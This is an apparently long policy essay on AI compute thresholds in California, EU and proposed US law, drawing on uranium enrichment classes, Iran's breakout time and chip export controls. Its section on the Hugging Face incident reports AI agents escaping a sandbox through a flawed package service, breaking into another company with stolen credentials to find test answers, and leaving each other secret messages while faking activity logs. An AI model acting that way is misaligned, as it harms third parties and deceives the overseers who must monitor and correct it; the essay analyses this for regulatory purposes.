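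Curl thinks California may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's. That would close the gap but be too broad on its own, since a small model that sorts emails could be assigned 10^26 FLOP from a teacher it barely resembles. Regulators could follow the uranium contract's approach and count the compute needed to train an equally capable model from scratch. This works for uranium because the trade has a standard unit for enrichment work. AI has no agreed conversion from capability to compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed, so two experts could give very different figures for the same model.

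A less ambitious version of New York's idea would require dangerous-capability tests for any general-purpose model distilled largely from a frontier model's outputs, and the developer's duties would depend on the results. The rule would still rely on developers to disclose what they had trained on. They might not always know, because public data now includes AI-written text. The Commission leaves public synthetic data out of its count for that reason.

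### Whether a model can move down a tier

When a plant dilutes HEU below 20 percent, the uranium leaves the stricter class. A model cannot leave a compute-based class in a similar way, because nobody can subtract training that has already happened. Under California's definition, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP stays a frontier model even if its developer later removes its knowledge of biology.

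In the EU, a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by using benchmark results or forecasts to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the upper tier, but the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission will not accept safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse dangerous requests, as grounds for leaving the tier, though the provider can use them to meet its duties.

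That is the right distinction for models whose weights are public. Refusals are a poor counterpart to down-blending because the model keeps the ability and a simple modification can bring it back. Removing the ability would be a closer counterpart, provided that restoring it took a large, noticeable effort. A drafter who wants to reward such removal could let a model move to a lower tier only after outside testers had used a stated amount of compute to try to retrain the ability and failed.

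### Who answers for a changed model

The next table applies the counting rules to five invented cases, using the more natural reading of California's definition of a frontier developer and the EU's indicative one-third figure.

| Change | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A company adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP to its own model of 9 × 10^25 | Becomes a frontier developer | Already presumed to pose systemic risk; the same duties continue |
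| An outsider adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP to that model instead | Frontier model with no frontier developer | Outsider is below a third and owes no provider duties |
| An outsider adds 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to a model of 3 × 10^25 | Outside the law | Outsider becomes provider of a model with systemic risk |
| An outsider uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to distil a model of 3 × 10^26 | Distilled model is outside the law | Basic provider duties, unless the Commission designates the model |
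| An outsider builds a team of agents on a model of 3 × 10^26 without training it | No new duties for the outsider | No new duties as a model provider |

California's definition of a frontier model counts all the compute used to train the model, including compute added after it changes hands. Its definition of a frontier developer counts only the compute that developer used, so in the second case the model qualifies but neither developer does. The one-third rule also counts only the modifier's own compute, but measures it as a share of the original model's. It therefore covers the third case but not the second, even though the outsider in the second used nearly twice as much compute.

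It is better to base how closely a model is examined on the model itself than on who owns it, because the danger does not shrink when ownership changes. Duties, however, should fall on someone who can carry them out. The original developer cannot test modifications it has never seen, and a small firm that downloads a model cannot reconstruct how someone else trained it. The EU makes a modifier responsible only for what it changed. This is a fair division, and California could adopt it without the one-third figure.

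Neither approach would catch the last case, and more training-compute accounting will not help, so the trigger has to depend on how people use the model. Rules could require a developer to repeat its capability tests when it gives a model substantially more tools, a much larger inference budget or the means to coordinate many copies. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer controls much of this and the requirement can be enforced. Once the weights are public, anyone can make the same changes, so the tests before release would have to include the strongest tools and largest inference budgets that users are likely to have.

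Drafters could fix one of the smaller problems with almost no extra work. The EU already requires providers of upper-tier models to report their training compute to the Commission to two significant figures. If the law also required developers to publish that figure with any weights they released, and each modifier to add its own, a company in Airbnb's position could work out the total without guessing.

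## Watching what gathers just below the line

A threshold changes the behaviour of people who never cross it. When duties begin abruptly at some figure, anyone just above it can avoid them all by dropping just below it. Reactor designers who want high performance without the rules for HEU, for instance, choose HALEU just under 20 percent. A government that might one day want weapon-grade uranium has a different reason to stop below a line, because it would then need little further enrichment. An inspector who measures only enrichment cannot tell these motives apart.

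### Iran's limits on grade, stock and machines

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded with the United States and other powers in 2015, limited Iranian enrichment to 3.67 percent, an ordinary power-reactor grade well inside the LEU class. That limit alone would have let Iran stockpile any amount of permitted uranium, so the agreement also capped the stockpile at the equivalent of 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin (Congressional Research Service, *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026). The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* adds that Iran had to cut its centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,104, use only its oldest models and stop enriching at its Fordow plant.

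The limit on enrichment was so low partly because most of the work comes early. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), a plant has done most of the work of reaching weapon grade by the time uranium reaches 20 percent. The plant has to remove most of the U-238 before the percentage of U-235 gets high. The Congressional Research Service likewise finds that uranium at 20 or 60 percent needs relatively little further effort to reach weapon grade. Uranium at 60 percent is therefore closer to weapon grade, about 90 percent, than the percentages suggest.

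President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. In April 2021 Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent, according to *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Uranium at that level is already HEU, so the only line it remains below is the customary one for weapon-grade uranium, which carries no safeguards duties of its own. Iran maintained that its programme was for peaceful reactor fuel, and a public US intelligence assessment in 2025 found that it was not building a weapon.

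### Breakout time as a measure of distance

Breakout time is the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one weapon. It doesn't include the time needed to build the weapon. Analysts estimate it from how much uranium the state has, how enriched that uranium is, how many centrifuges are available and how well they work, so it reflects more than the enrichment percentage alone.

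| Date | Breakout time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 2 to 3 months | US government |
| January 2016, with the limits in force | 12 months or more | US government |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Range given by the Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | State Department official |
| May 2025 | "Probably less than one week" | US Defense Intelligence Agency |

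The fall in warning time between 2016 and 2020 is the most instructive for someone drafting thresholds. In June 2020 Iran was enriching uranium to only 4.5 percent, less than one point above the agreed limit, but at least half of the original year's warning was gone. Its stockpile was well over the cap, and it was running several hundred advanced centrifuges alongside the old ones.

Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council at the time, wrote that negotiators chose a one-year breakout time to leave enough time for an international response to any move towards a weapon. President Obama acknowledged that breakout time would shrink again as provisions expired (Michigan Public, 2015).

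The measure has serious weaknesses. The Arms Control Association points out that estimates often assume the worst case and describe a country's capacity, not its intentions. Iran's breakout time fell sharply in 2019 and 2020 without any sign that its leaders had decided to build a bomb. The one-year figure also assumed that Iran would use declared plants, although the US government had long thought it more likely that Iran would use secret ones. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the concept was useful for setting negotiating goals and for "selling it politically", which is a more modest claim than saying it measured the danger.

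Reducing the stockpile can't recover all of the lost breakout time. Iran could dilute its uranium, ship it abroad or dismantle centrifuges, but CSIS warned that what Iranian engineers had learned from advanced centrifuges and 60 percent enrichment might make long breakout times impossible to restore. State Department officials agreed that even a full return to the JCPOA's limits would have left a breakout time of less than a year.

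### When inspectors lose count

Monitoring a stock requires continued access to it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent on June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. The agency decided by the end of that month to withdraw its inspectors, and a year later it could give no information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts".

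By mid-November 2026 the uranium was still unaccounted for. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency repeated that it needed access to the bombed sites. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had said in March that he believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, and inspectors still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held any nuclear material.

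Iran told the UN nuclear agency that it could not discuss renewed inspections while the United States threatened further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran also refused to send its enriched uranium abroad.

Estimating breakout time now requires guessing about both the uranium stock and the centrifuges, because inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021. Satellite images can fill only a small part of the gap. In early 2026 they showed regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

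American demands have focused on Iran's enrichment capacity as well as the stock. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance asked in October for a "meaningful" reduction in that capacity, though it was unclear exactly what he meant.

### Chips designed to fit an export limit

American controls on AI chips show how quickly an industry can redesign its products around a threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a Commerce Department rule, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. It set one threshold for processing performance and another, 600 gigabytes per second, for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence under that test only if it reached both.

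Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had about $400 million in quarterly sales at risk. Fortune (2023) reported that it soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, whose data transfer was below the 600-gigabyte line. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the bureau's view that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The rule limited a property that Nvidia could reduce without losing much of the training capability that worried officials. A uranium supplier has no such option, because getting under the 20 percent line means supplying less enriched uranium.

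In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-transfer test. A data-center chip still needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on the bureau's performance scale. A chip scoring as little as 1,600 now needed one too if its performance density, meaning performance divided by chip area, was at least 5.92. The density test helps pick out newer designs, whereas lowering the line to 1,600 without it would have caught old data-center chips and gaming chips that officials did not want to control.

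The density test also addressed accumulation. Officials worried about companies "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily. Enough chips below the line could do the work of chips above it. The same problem led the JCPOA's negotiators to cap Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

The new rule also required sellers to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security before exporting certain chips that performed just below the level requiring a license. For exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, sellers had to give at least 25 days' notice, according to CSET. A notification requirement like this lets a regulator see products gathering near a threshold before deciding whether to move it.

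The timing of an announcement matters too, because buyers can react before a rule takes effect. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials answered industry complaints about the speed of the 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and acquire key manufacturing equipment. Companies also need time to prepare for an AI threshold, but a long delay could encourage them to rush out models the rule was meant to cover.

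Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with three more compliant chips, the H20, L20 and L2, according to TechSpot's *US government warns Nvidia against circumventing China export restriction by redesigning chips*. The government later banned sales of the H20 to China, then reversed the ban in August 2025 in exchange for a 15 percent cut, according to The Wire China (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes licensing in January 2026 that reopened a route for sales of another Nvidia chip, the H200. Better information about products near a threshold is of limited use if officials have not decided what they are trying to prevent.

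### Lawful design and evasion

Nvidia stayed within the 2022 rule by designing chips to fit it. CSET says chip designers "legally developed chips below the control thresholds". Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, admitted that export controls had traditionally worked this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'*. But she warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line and the chip still enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day", according to Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*.

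The Chinese company Huawei, by contrast, violated the controls by buying more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, through shell companies, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. One way to separate the two cases is to ask whether an official who knew all the facts would find a breach. Nvidia's chips would pass because their published specifications were under the limit, but Huawei's purchases would not, because they depended on officials not knowing who the buyer was.

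Iran's enrichment above 3.67 percent fits neither description. It exceeded an agreed limit, but Iran told the IAEA about its steps in advance and presented them as pressure for sanctions relief. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 over concealment, specifically undeclared material and activities at undeclared sites.

A regulator needs investigators and penalties to deal with evasion, but if many companies lawfully design dangerous products to sit just under a line, the measure needs to change. Raimondo's threat of next-day controls would have compensated for a poor measure by acting quickly, but the government didn't work that fast. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, and the Institute for Progress reports that H800s and H20s made up the vast majority of the Nvidia chips used to train two prominent DeepSeek models. Raimondo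 complained that her $200 million budget was about the cost of a few fighter jets, as Fortune (2023) reported. Even if the government could act that fast, next-day controls would remove much of the advantage of a numerical rule, because companies could no longer rely on the number when planning products.

An AI statute can explicitly distinguish a developer that complies by planning a smaller training run to stay under 10^26 FLOP from one that breaks the law by leaving out computation it is required to count. The law should not treat the choice of a smaller run as misconduct, but it could still let the regulator test the resulting model, provided that it grants this power beforehand.

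### Whether AI developers stop short of compute thresholds

There is no solid public evidence on whether AI developers' training runs cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic trained some Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, but that does not show that the threshold influenced the size of the runs. Cost, the number of available chips or a better training method could also explain it.

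Good evidence would be unusually many models just under a threshold and unusually few just over it, if that pattern was absent before the law. But few models are near either figure, and outsiders often have only estimates of their training compute. The EU's 30 percent tolerance would blur the pattern further. A developer whose honest estimate is a range that includes 10^25 FLOP has a reason to report the lower end, so reported figures could cluster below the threshold even if the training runs did not.

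Incentives to stay below a compute threshold are also weaker than the one Nvidia faced. Nvidia could lose all Chinese sales of a chip above the export line, while a developer above a compute threshold mainly has to test, report and publish. For a leading company, a more capable model is probably worth far more than avoiding those duties. Clustering would be more likely if lawmakers required a licence or imposed a ban at the same thresholds.

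The EU's one-third rule for modified models may be a better place to look for clustering just below a threshold. A modifier just over that line may be able to trim its training by a few percent, lose little quality, and avoid the full upper-tier duties, which would be a large saving.

Legislators could collect better evidence by copying the notification band for chips. A developer whose model exceeded half the compute threshold could report the training run's total compute and date, without having to test the model. A few years of filings would show whether runs were clustering just below the threshold. The regulator would also know which models might cross it with further training.

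### A breakout time for AI

Some advocates of a pause in frontier AI development would set the capability limit by time. Developers would have to stop while a well-resourced group, starting from the best permitted model or one whose weights were already public, would still need two or three years to reach a gravely dangerous capability. A treaty could allow more capable models if it limited chips more tightly, since both affect how long that would take.

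This approach has an advantage over asking whether a model is dangerous today, because a harmless model can still bring a dangerous one much closer, just as a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent greatly shortens the path to weapon-grade material. Basing the threshold on the time governments need to notice and respond would also give a reason for setting it at a particular level, which few compute thresholds have.

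Nobody can yet estimate the distance to an AI capability threshold. Analysts of Iran's nuclear programme knew what material a weapon required, and they had more than a decade of IAEA reports on Iran's oldest centrifuges. The United States also ran a set of the same machines to test its assumptions, according to a *New York Times* report cited by the Arms Control Association. Even so, because of uncertainty about Iran's newer centrifuges and the makeup of its uranium stock, estimates in 2020 of the time needed to produce the material ranged from three to six months.

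AI researchers have no agreed end point and no reliable rate of progress. AISI has estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 8 months, and has also estimated that it doubles every 4.7 months. If the best permitted model can handle tasks that take an expert 4 hours, and serious danger begins at some longer task, the table shows how the time remaining differs between the two estimates.

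| Danger begins at tasks of | Doublings needed | Time left at 8 months each | Time left at 4.7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 2 | 16 months | 9 months |
| 32 hours | 3 | 24 months | 14 months |
| 64 hours | 4 | 32 months | 19 months |

The answers run from 9 to 32 months, and two later models exceeded both trends. The 4-hour starting point would also be uncertain, as METR's trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol showed. These trends also describe well-funded companies working openly. A group violating a pause might have fewer chips and staff, but it could start with stolen weights. Unlike enriched uranium, which doesn't make centrifuges spin faster, the group's current model could also speed up work on the next one.

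Iran's breakout time was also a rough estimate, but it helped negotiators because inspectors could check the stock and the declared centrifuges, and analysts broadly understood how changes in either affected the result. But with a range as wide as 9 to 32 months, each party to an AI treaty could choose the estimate that suited it.

A drafter can still monitor the factors that bring a threshold closer without estimating how many months remain. These include the number of chips a developer controls, the size of its planned training runs, the abilities of the best model with public weights, and the security of stronger models that remain private. The JCPOA set separate limits on Iran's enrichment level, uranium stockpile and centrifuges, and inspectors could check each one directly. An AI rule could likewise require a new review when any of these factors crosses a stated level.

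## Revising a threshold as the technology moves

Uranium enriched to 20 percent is the same material today as it was in 1954, which is one reason the 20 percent threshold has lasted so long. A compute threshold for AI is not stable in this way, because developers keep finding better training methods and training with 10^26 FLOP produces a more capable model each year. If a statute sets a compute threshold, someone has to be able to revise it as these methods improve.

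### Two ways a fixed number drifts

As developers spend more on training, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold. The Biden administration chose 10^26 FLOP in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The Center also cites an Epoch AI forecast of roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which means the count would nearly double every year. A small state office might read every filing about a handful of models, but it would need far more staff to read them for 200.

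The forecast is uncertain because outsiders have to estimate training compute, which leading developers usually keep secret. In December 2026 Anthropic said that people generally overestimate how much compute it uses.

Better methods cause a different problem because they let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, so a model that would once have been above the threshold can fall below it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from late 2025, says algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled about every 16 months. It warns that an unchanged threshold will still cover older, inefficient models but miss new ones that are just as powerful.

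The table shows how much this drift depends on the rate, for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The first row uses the 16-month doubling, and the other two rates are assumptions for comparison.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (doubling every 16 months) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | About 4 years 5 months |
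| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 2 years 1 month |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |

The 16-month figure may already be too slow. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. He also said that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research that produces these algorithms.

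The two drifts call for opposite corrections. A law's threshold has to rise as training runs grow if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, but it has to fall as methods improve if the law is meant to cover a fixed level of danger. *California SB 53* (2025) has both aims, since it directs officials to keep its definition matched to the most advanced models but defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm. Officials must decide which aim matters more before they recommend a new figure.

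A threshold would need less revision if its measure reflected improvements in training methods. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Better methods can lower this loss without more compute. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a limit on loss alone would ignore any ability that stage adds.

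### The Hugging Face incident

A second threshold in California's act sets how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. This threshold failed its first major test in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents escaped through the sandbox's one outside connection, a service that fetched software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and broke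 into it with the help of stolen credentials.

Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He meant the act's definition of a critical safety incident, which is separate from the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines that definition, which lists four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or a death. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and its financial cost was limited. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

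The act's exclusion for evaluations seems narrower than KQED suggests in reporting that it expressly covers the kind OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies to a test designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself, and Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skill on a set task. They consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties.

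They also doubted in July that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The evidence of deception is therefore stronger than when Snow spoke, though the condition about catastrophic risk remains.

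This shows a flaw in the definition that a different number would not fix. A developer cannot tell whether it must report an incident until it knows whether its model was deceptive and how much evidence the incident provides about future catastrophes, but officials need the report to find out those same things.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Few people would want that, since a flood of trivial reports could bury the important ones. But Arnold and Llerena note that current laws require little more in a report than a date and a brief summary. For these short reports, they would widen the definition of a reportable incident to include unexpected behaviour and security failures. They would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

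Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI also wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This wording closely fits the Hugging Face attack and may be too narrow. A model that escaped and ran unnoticed on rented computers, without touching anyone's confidential data, could fall outside it. The federal FRONTIER bill is broader. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four triggers require no harm, and one of those three is loss of control of a model.

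OpenAI was still subject to other laws despite the reporting gap. California's attorney general sued the company on November 16, and *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. But lawsuits are a poor substitute for incident reports, because the state has to hear about an incident before it can investigate.

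#### What the state recommended in November

California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* two days after the lawsuit. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with outside experts under Governor Newsom's September executive order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the report's main recommendations. The state would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

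Testing during development would address the main feature of the July incident, since at least one of the models involved was unreleased. The announcement calls for the state, instead of the companies, to set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Its recommendations include no new compute figure.

Taken literally, "all AI companies" includes a two-person firm that fine-tunes a chatbot. Such a firm can now easily tell that the act does not apply to it. To keep that benefit, the legislature would need either some lower limit or standards light enough for any firm to meet. It may have to choose soon, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

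### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

McCandlish said on December 4 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, California's compute threshold. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI ability, and some took considerably less compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes his clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, which California also counts. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still be above the threshold.

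One model above 10^26 FLOP is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer in California, so it would still need a safety framework. But some duties apply only to frontier models, which are those above that threshold. If Anthropic trained a leading model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, it would not have to publish a transparency report for it. It also would not have to report an accident with the model, even a fatal one, because every kind of critical safety incident in the act involves a frontier model.

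According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that reliance on the 10^26 line had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The state's explanation does not support this. The incident was not severe enough to qualify, and a lower compute line would not have changed that. Reliance on the compute line can still leave incidents outside regulation, because a better incident definition would not help with a model below the line.

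Anthropic supported California's act in 2025 but called its threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. At the rates in the table, this tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress if training efficiency triples each year, or more than four years at the slower historical pace. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their figures.

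David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the same 10^25 FLOP threshold in a federal bill that he says Anthropic wrote. At the start of an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he argued that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and might gain an advantage from them. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* adds that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

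McCandlish's remarks weaken that comparison. If some models below 10^26 FLOP are at the frontier, the compute of the largest models is a poor guide to where the threshold belongs. His figures don't affect the argument about cost, though. At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Cheaper chips would bring more companies over the threshold every year, which is presumably why Sacks wrote "eventually".

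A legislature could meet most of this objection by lowering the compute line but keeping a revenue test like California's for the heaviest duties. Letting providers contest their placement, as the EU does, would also help, because a small firm with an unremarkable model could make its case once and avoid the full duties. Without such relief, Sacks has the stronger argument on cost. He and McCandlish could both be right about who would bear the burden, since Anthropic might have the most models above the new line and still spend little on compliance relative to its income.

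Legislators cannot keep lowering the compute threshold indefinitely. According to backslashN, McCandlish's figures are bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. But a lower threshold requires regulators to track more computers and covers more harmless models, so at some point testing capabilities becomes a more efficient way to identify dangerous models.

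### Who may change the number

Earlier versions of California's law gave officials more power over its definitions than they have now. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had the Government Operations Agency update the definition of a "covered model" every year by regulation, subject to a board's approval. The old definition would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a new one, so a missed deadline would not have left the state without a rule. The bill would also have raised its dollar amounts automatically with inflation. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, only the legislature could change the rule that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train.

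In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted by KQED). The act he signed the next year still depends on a model's size, and it gives officials less power to correct this than an earlier draft did. The July 2025 draft allowed the attorney general to update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking (California Assembly, 2025). By September, legislators had replaced that power with yearly recommendations, according to a later analysis for the California Assembly.

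The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. A new California statute ordinarily takes effect the January after it passes, so even if legislators accept the recommendations that year, the definition would not change until January 2028. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given ability will have fallen by two-thirds between those dates. Legislators may also do nothing, and the act sets no penalty for that.

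Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the thresholds without a new statute to account for developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. The EU's figure also rests on a relative standard, because the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission can therefore update an outdated number without changing the law's purpose.

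A relative definition can also do without a number. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. In December 2026 California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill that would limit the share of computing power the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

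Regulating only the five most advanced companies keeps the regulator's work manageable, because the list cannot grow to 200. But the sixth company may be nearly as advanced as the fifth, and a model does not become safer when competitors overtake it. Iran's 20 percent uranium likewise remained HEU when the country began enriching to 60 percent. Under a purely relative definition, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might leave the regulated class after a year or two, just as many more developers became able to build one like it. A relative definition is better suited to duties that concern the pace of the frontier, such as limits on self-improvement, than to protection against a particular harm.

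Legislators could also give a threshold an expiry date. If a threshold of 10^26 FLOP applied only until the end of 2028, they would have to renew or change it by then, or it would lapse. A deadlocked legislature might let it lapse by accident, so the statute should set a default. For example, the threshold could fall to 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2029 unless lawmakers choose another figure.

An automatic schedule fixes several future changes at once. SB 1047's inflation clause worked this way, but governments publish reliable inflation figures, and there is no comparable index for AI efficiency. If legislators lowered the threshold on the assumption that efficiency doubles every 16 months, but it actually tripled every year, the threshold would be about three times too high after two years.

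| Way of revising | Who decides | What it gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly recommendations (California) | Legislature | Elected lawmakers answer for each change | The change comes late or never |
| Delegated act (EU) | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No new statute needed | Developers may find the line harder to predict |
| Definition relative to leading models | Officials who compare models | The class stays small and current | Dangerous older models drop out |
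| Expiry date | Legislature, by a deadline | Lawmakers must look again | The rule lapses |
| Automatic schedule | Legislature, once | Developers know the line years ahead | The guess about progress is wrong |

### Changing the line without surprising developers

Developers plan large training runs well in advance, and California's criteria give weight to whether they can tell beforehand if a definition covers them. A power to revise the threshold quickly makes that harder to predict. Yet *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that rules made too early can entrench ineffective policies, while delay can leave society exposed to serious risks.

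How much notice developers need depends on the duty. A company can start reporting incidents within weeks of learning that a law covers its model, but it cannot retroactively secure the weights of a model it finished training last year. Officials could apply a new threshold to incident reporting almost immediately, and apply the heavier duties only to training runs that begin after a stated date.

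Legislators could also limit how far officials may move the threshold. A statute could let an agency choose any figure between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP once a year and require it to publish its reasons, with the old figure staying in force if the agency did nothing. Developers planning a run of 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^26 FLOP would then know whether the law covered them. Only those planning runs between the two figures would be unsure, and the present dispute is about their models. This would be better than California's current procedure, because officials could respond to new evidence within a year and developers would still know the limits of any change.

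Coordinating changes across states is harder. New York and Illinois use California's compute figure and the same definition of a critical safety incident. If California alone moved to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, developers would again face different definitions in different states. The three legislatures could avoid this by adopting a common figure that one body updates, but two of them would then have to accept changes made elsewhere. States that want a shared threshold may have to change it more slowly than any one of them would like.

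Whoever can revise the threshold will also need better data. Developers make no filings under California's act for models below 10^26 FLOP, so the Department of Technology cannot tell from filings how many capable models fall below the threshold. McCandlish volunteered Anthropic's figures less than a month before the department's first recommendations were due, and he acknowledged that publishing them put the company at a competitive disadvantage. A confidential annual report from each large developer, listing the training compute and main test results of every model it released, would provide the same evidence without that disadvantage.
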